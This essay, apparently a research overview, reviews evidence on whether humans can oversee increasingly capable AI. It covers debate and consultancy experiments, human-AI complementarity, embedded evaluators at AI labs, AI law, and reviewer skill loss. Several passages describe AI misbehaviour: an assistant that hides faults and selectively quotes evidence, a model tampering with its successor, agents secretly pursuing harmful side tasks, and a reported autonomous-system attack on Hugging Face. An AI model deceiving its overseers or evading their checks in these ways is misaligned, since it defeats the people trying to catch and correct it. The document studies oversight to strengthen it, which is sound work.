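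People also can't look for shared assumptions in thousands of papers they haven't read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. To score the new studies, a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have much less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. But the new studies could repeat a false assumption from the original research and still score well, because the score would measure only how well they predict the original conclusions. People reading the new studies would have to look for such assumptions themselves.

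People would also have to repeat these checks for each generation of models. Testing an AI reviewer on today's models shows how well it detects today's failures. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, current models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, but later models may not. If people check only Agent 0 independently, everything they believe about Agent 5 depends on five rounds of AI research. Adding new evidence of their own at every round, such as freshly planted errors or a secret test that no model has seen, gives them a chance to catch an error in one assessment before the next model inherits it.

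## Does AI help make human judges more accurate?

Questions with known answers can also show whether AI help makes people better judges. Researchers give non-experts a task that they find hard, offer them an AI assistant, and compare their answers with those of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes this design, which researchers call sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The benefit of the help is the share of the gap that it closes:

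gap closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy unaided) / (expert accuracy − accuracy unaided)

If non-experts get 60% right unaided and 75% with help, and experts get 90%, the help has closed half the gap.

This doesn't mean that the non-experts were overseeing the AI. If the AI gets 80% right by itself, people who copied all its answers would have closed two-thirds of the gap, so people who reached 75% made its answers worse. Several different outcomes can look like success:

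- People score higher with AI help than without it.
- People with AI help score higher than the AI does alone.
- People judge better later, when the AI is gone.

People can make more accurate judgments with AI help by copying a good AI. To be more accurate than the AI, they have to catch some of its mistakes, which is what oversight requires. Only an improvement that lasts after they stop using the AI could offset a loss of skill.

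### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare a debate between two advisers with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI is structured like consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Early results favoured debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the advisers knew things that the human judges did not, and the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. More skilled advisers made debate work better and consultancy work worse. Many mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In the best-known result from 2024, by Khan and colleagues, people answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, against a baseline of 60%, according to the Longterm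 Wiki, an online reference on AI risk.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single copy. The overall change after advice was small because accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for the false answer.

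Judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it after a debate than after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change, and reports that debate's overall advantage was 4 to 10 points.

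The most recent test with human judges used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

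The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because each question had two possible answers and judges who started at 41.3% accuracy would have averaged 50% by guessing at random the second time. Groups did better. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

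Even with debate, people did far worse than AI models alone. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges got 85–93% of the answers right before seeing any debate. Debate then helped some and not others. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance.

### An adviser that is usually right

Making the AI adviser wrong half the time is useful in an experiment because participants then gain nothing by trusting it blindly. But real models are right much more often, so people have good reason to defer to them and less reason to look for mistakes.

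In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four questions each, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. People could talk to GPT-3.5, which they were told was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-3.5 answered exactly one of the four questions wrong. People got 55% right before the conversation and 71% afterwards, which was still less than the 75% GPT-3.5 got alone.

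People reached the right answer about 82% of the time when GPT-3.5's own answer was right, but in 72 of 192 cases (38%) when it was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent liar, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

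Half of the participants had first read arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but their overall lead (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check that answer. The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% right, those without it got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%.

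Doing the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer, so people could follow every suggestion carefully and still miss the mistake.

These results cast doubt on an encouraging 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outscored both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). People may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That raises the score while people know things the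 model doesn't, but it stops working as models learn more.

### Critiques of code and text

In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, when people had model-written critiques to help them, most of the flaws they reported came directly from the critiques. The experiments therefore show that people and the model found more flaws together, but not that people became better at noticing flaws themselves.

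*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human reviewers, OpenAI's AI critics, and the two working together. The critics found more bugs in AI-written code than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

Even experts miss many errors when they check an AI's judgements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives, where the AI had missed something. Experts also usually kept their own ratings, revising 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

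Those rates would be much less useful if errors were rare. If 50 of 1,000 ratings were wrong, the experts would object to 22 of the wrong ratings and 95 of the correct ones, so fewer than one in five objections would be justified.

### Dividing the work

The best evidence that people can add something to a stronger AI comes from a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to rate 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or not. The raters' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people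 also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for people without help, but they did significantly worse than people without help when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, and did about as well as people without help when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, with one write-up for each verdict. It neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it.

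People had much less to add in a broader test of general knowledge, reading, fact-checking and spotting deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two according to their confidence gave an accuracy of 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing would have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, which made it a poor guide to when people should take over.

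Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The table assumes that experts are always right. It shows how much of the gap people and AI closed together, and how much the AI would have closed alone.

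| Experiment | People unaided | People and AI | AI alone | Gap closed together | Gap closed by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with GPT-3.5 | 55% | 71% | 75% | 36% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues, choosing by confidence | 49.9% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 39% | 38% |
| Jain and colleagues, people see evidence only | 80.6% | 91.3% | 87.7% | 55% | 37% |

People added a useful amount of accuracy only in the fact-checking experiment. There, the AI's confidence showed fairly reliably which sentences it was likely to get wrong, and people could look up the facts themselves.

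### After the AI is gone

An AI assistant that makes people more accurate while they use it could still leave them worse at judging alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. In each session, they discussed some items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during the discussions, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

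This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it appears. Unaided accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly over the month. It declined only in the test right after the conversation, when people may have been tired or still in the habit of waiting for the chatbot's opinion. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so we don't know how accuracy would have changed without it. Still, the study found no sign that a month of good explanations taught people to spot fakes.

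Practice may teach human judges more than AI help does. In the fact-checking experiments, individual raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Some raters may have worked with AI help in between, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the help. By the last round, showing people the AI's evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than people without help.

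Carro and colleagues looked for a different kind of learning by testing some judges on a claim about the debate's topic that the debate itself had not covered. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Experiments have often found that people score higher with AI help, and occasionally that a person working with a stronger AI scores higher than the AI alone. But they have not shown that people judge better after the help is removed.

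### From known answers to misalignment

No expert knows whether a real model is misaligned, so when people use an assistant to judge this, nobody can calculate how much of the gap it closes or tell good help from bad. The closest evidence comes from the deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study. On 64 questions from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent may be secretly working on a harmful side task, people were right 42.2% of the time and GPT-5-mini 57.8%. On another set of 60 questions, people did about as well as the AI (83.3% against 81.7%).

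Splitting a question into parts and asking people about the parts where the AI was unsure raised scores on several reading and knowledge tasks, but not on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. If so, help that works well on factual questions may not help an overseer notice deception.

The judges would also start with expectations about the model. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned may already lean towards believing it, because it is usually right about other things. In their experiment, people with that kind of expectation became more confident in wrong answers after twenty minutes of research.

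A more serious problem is that the assistant may have the same fault as the AI it helps people judge. In most of these experiments, the assistant was wrong because researchers had told it to argue for the false answer or because it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. A misaligned assistant, like Rushing's adviser, could be reliable on almost everything except what it is hiding, and a second copy in a debate might hide the same thing. Showing people only evidence seems safer because they can check quotations, but a misaligned assistant would still choose what to quote.

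*When does debate help a weak judge?*, based on experiments with AI judges, recommends two checks before using debate on a new kind of task. The critic should be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge should try to verify critiques rather than take them on trust. Both are sensible, but checking the first requires examples with known answers.

The methods may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI.

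### A trial with planted misalignment

Researchers could create cases with known answers by training hidden aims into some models. One team might prepare 40 models, of which 20 secretly leave security holes in code for one company and 20 are sound. Without knowing which models were sound, a second team would recruit 420 engineers and give each the logs and test results of 20 models. The engineers would decide whether each model had a hidden aim.

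Sixty of the engineers would work unaided. The rest would have an AI assistant that gave its verdict with reasons, showed only evidence, or debated a second copy of itself. Half of the engineers with each kind of assistant would get a sound one, and the other half would get one with the same hidden aim as the faulty models. Researchers would also record how well each assistant did alone. With 60 engineers in each of the seven groups, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference between two groups, if the standard deviation of engineers' scores was 13 points. Three months later, all the engineers would judge ten new models without help.

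If engineers who saw only evidence did better than both the unaided engineers and the assistant alone, even when the assistant had the hidden aim, that would strongly support the view that AI can make people better overseers. If these engineers did better only with a sound assistant, developers would have to establish that the assistant was sound before relying on it, which is the problem they wanted its help with. If these engineers did no better than the others three months later, the benefit would last only as long as they had the assistant.

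Planted aims, like planted errors, may be easier to find than real ones. The trial should therefore include some models whose developers discovered real misbehaviour only after release, along with the evidence that was available before release.

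## Whose judgement keeps AI under control, and can it be preserved?

Very few people will ever examine first-hand whether a leading AI model has a hidden aim. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even counting the safety teams at the laboratories and in government, there may be only hundreds of specialists who do this kind of checking.

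### Specialists and the public

On one view, AI stays under control as long as those few hundred specialists remain good at their jobs. If a dentist can no longer tell a real photograph from a fake one, a safety researcher can still read training logs as well as before. Protecting the specialists would also be cheap. If it cost $100,000 a year to keep each of 500 people in practice, one large developer could pay the $50 million annual bill alone.

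The opposing view is that these specialists come from the same schools and first jobs as everyone else. If everyone's abilities decline together, a small fall in the average can cut the number of people who meet a high standard by more than half. Suppose skill at weighing evidence follows a bell curve, and safety research needs people at least three standard deviations above average, which is about 1,350 in a million. If the whole curve moves down by half a standard deviation, only about 230 in a million still meet that standard.

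But AI may not affect everyone's understanding in the same way. In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils who were already good at maths gained most from an AI tutor, so AI could produce both better specialists and a worse-informed public. Forethought distinguishes raising the floor (improving everyone's understanding) from raising the ceiling (improving the very clearest thinking), and leaves open which of the two a good outcome depends on.

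The ability of the best specialists clearly matters more than everyone else's for finding a hidden fault in a model. But specialists can check only what they have access to, which depends partly on whether other people demand that access. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, at a time when the public was worried about catastrophic risks. Anthropic had also said it would set up such a programme, so rivalry may have mattered as much as public concern.

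Legislators can also press for evidence. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of a UK House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about its redactions to METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). To ask about the redactions, Byrne needed to understand only that a conclusion is worth less without its evidence, not how to analyse training data. Voters need about the same understanding to care about the answer.

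A wide gap between how well the best-informed people and everyone else understand the world could be dangerous in itself. Forethought raises the possibility that elites will keep a clear view of the world for themselves while deliberately leaving everyone else with a distorted one. Education might not be enough to prevent this. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay argues that the larger task may be motivating people to seek the truth, because people who feel threatened often care more about loyalty to their group than about accuracy.

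### Who checks the developers

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with its successor. The paper adds that the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot assess by testing the model alone.

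Developers have therefore begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Most of the terms in the table come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

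| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
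| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The developers control most of the access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part in the six-week pilot and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors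 can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Control over publication is more evenly shared. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. OpenAI cannot make Apollo Research remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

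Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The points about staff and authority are hard to dispute, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that part of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR can voice an independent judgement, but Anthropic still decides what to do about it. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes may achieve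 little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

### What the law requires

American states have begun to require some disclosure from AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2028, Illinois will also become the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

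These laws still depend on good judgement. A company can report an incident only after somebody notices it, and Anthropic's July 2026 search of its cybersecurity tests missed an incident that staff found the following month. The Illinois audits will need people who understand AI development, whom the laboratories also want to hire.

The EU's AI Act contains rules about the people who oversee AI. For high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that overseers can understand, override and stop them, and can stay alert to automation bias. Under Article 26, an employer or hospital that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, in force since February 2025, requires companies to ensure their staff have enough AI literacy.

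The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most uses, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so the refund engineer would usually fall outside these rules anyway.

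None of the three articles requires employers to give overseers practice without AI or to test their unaided skill regularly. A regulator might argue that someone who has lost the skill no longer has the "necessary competence", but would need a test result to show it. The World Economic Forum piece says the Act largely assumes that the relationship between human competence and machine capability is stable, and proposes requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system. It also points out that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

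### Making overseers stop and think

Mitchell and colleagues blame the design of AI agents for much of the decline in oversight and propose dozens of remedies. One group of remedies, which they call strategic friction, makes people think before they approve anything. For example, the refund engineer might have to write down the correct refund before seeing the agent's figure, which would prevent anchoring. Or the screen might display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" before a risky change.

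Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from earlier research on people and machines but don't test them on people who oversee agents. The Google DeepMind fact-checking study offers indirect support, because people coped better with the AI's mistakes when they saw its evidence but not its verdict.

Requiring written answers takes time, however. If an agent asks for 60 approvals a day and each answer takes three minutes, the engineer loses three hours. A company could reduce this by deciding beforehand which actions need approval. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and 480 of the others only read harmless files. If the agent can read those files without asking, the engineer has 20 requests to consider instead of 500, one of which is dangerous. This works only if the rules don't let the agent take the dangerous action without approval.

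Companies have good commercial reasons not to add friction. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A developer that adds delays may lose customers to one that doesn't, and customers who mainly measure output will probably switch the delays off.

Employers can also use remedies that don't depend on overseers noticing that they are tired, such as scheduling breaks, splitting a long review between several people, or moving staff between assisted and unassisted work. If reviewers spend a fifth of their time on other work, the employer needs 25% more of them to cover the same hours. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval, and that employers should reward careful checking. Money and immediate feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, but an employer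 usually can't tell reviewers straight away whether they were right.

Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the changes get more complex. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the records to judge people's performance. Reviewers would also learn to game the measure, perhaps by leaving a file open without reading it.

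### Practice without AI

The World Economic Forum article wants people who work with AI to practise regularly without it, as pilots do without autopilot. Studies of pilots partly support this. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights and so get less practice, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study compared existing groups of pilots rather than assigning some to practise more, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

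Pilots may lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their skills at controlling the aircraft by hand and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Those tasks are closer to what the refund engineer has to do when an agent fails. Writing routine code by hand every Friday might therefore help less than diagnosing real failures with the agent switched off.

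Practising without AI reduces output by a larger share as AI improves. Suppose an engineer produces one unit of work a day alone and three with an agent. Working alone for one day in ten lowers their output over those ten days from 30 units to 28, a loss of about 7%. If a better agent raises their output to 20 units a day, the same day of practice lowers the ten-day total by 9.5%.

Airlines can't easily skip training because pilots have to pass regular checks to keep flying, and rival airlines have to pay for the same checks. A software company that gave its engineers a day to practise without AI would bear the cost alone. Much of the benefit might go to a later employer, or to the public if the practice helped prevent a disaster.

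### Protecting a group of experts

If practice for everyone costs too much, a society could protect the expertise of a smaller group. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. In AI safety, this could mean paying 100 researchers to spend half their time working on problems without AI. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year, the unaided half would cost $20 million a year.

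Nobody has shown that researchers who set aside time to work without AI would remain good at oversight. A researcher who rarely used AI might keep a strong grasp of statistics but know little about how the latest models fail, so working without AI half the time might be better than doing so all the time. These researchers would also need access to current models, which developers could refuse under today's arrangements.

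Ambitious researchers would have reasons to stay away, because colleagues who used AI full time would publish more and get better jobs. A government could offer permanent posts to make up for this, but the value of the expertise might not become obvious for years, and a team that had not yet caught any problems would be easy to cut when budgets were tight.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

An organisation can test whether these remedies work by planting known errors in an AI system's output and counting how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors canaries, and suggest that employers give reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

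Planted errors may also improve people's attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who rarely see an error may similarly miss more of them, and planting extra errors would make the search feel more worthwhile. But a company that tests reviewers in a special session full of errors will probably overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work.

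A single reviewer's result is imprecise. If somebody catches 14 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. An employer would need about 290 planted faults before a fall and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that a team's catch rate had dropped from 80% to 70%. For a team of 30, that is only about ten per person each time, but somebody has to create realistic faults and keep them out of the live software.

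The results can also help to estimate how many real faults remain:

real faults in total ≈ real faults found / share of planted faults found

If reviewers find 200 of 250 planted faults and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real faults, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Real faults are often harder to find, so ten is better read as a minimum.

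Existing results suggest that many organisations would find that their reviewers miss a lot of errors if they tested them. The experts in *EduPanel*, for example, missed more than half of the planted errors. A company that measured a rate like this would have to spend money on improving it or explain to a court, after an accident, why it had not. Companies can avoid that choice by never testing their reviewers and assuming that they are good. Laws could remove this option by requiring developers to report catch rates, and the Illinois auditors could plant the errors themselves.

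### Rebuilding lost ability

If these measures came too late, an organisation would have to rebuild the ability it had lost. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons had to do something similar when it needed more of a material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of how it made the material, and almost all the staff who knew how to do it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) reported in *Nuclear Weapons* that the problem added $69 million to the cost of refurbishing a warhead and delayed the work by at least a year.

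The agency at least knew what it needed to make, whereas people overseeing AI would be trying to catch up with systems that were still improving. Suppose a company takes three months to discover that its reviewers have got worse, and six months to retrain them. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the tasks AI can handle would become nearly six times as long in those nine months, so the reviewers could regain all their old skill and still be unable to do the job.

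Slowing down AI would give people more time. OpenAI stopped some of its AI training for two weeks in July 2026, but a company would find it much harder to stop for nine months while its competitors continued. A society that had lost its experts might need years to train new ones. AI tutors could help people learn faster, as the university trials of instructors' own tools suggest, but people learning to detect misalignment would have to be careful about relying on a tutor that might be misaligned.

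The speed of recovery would depend heavily on how many experts were left to teach. If every expert could train three others every two years, 30 experts would become 480 after four years, while three would become only 48. The smaller group would also have less time to check AI systems while teaching.
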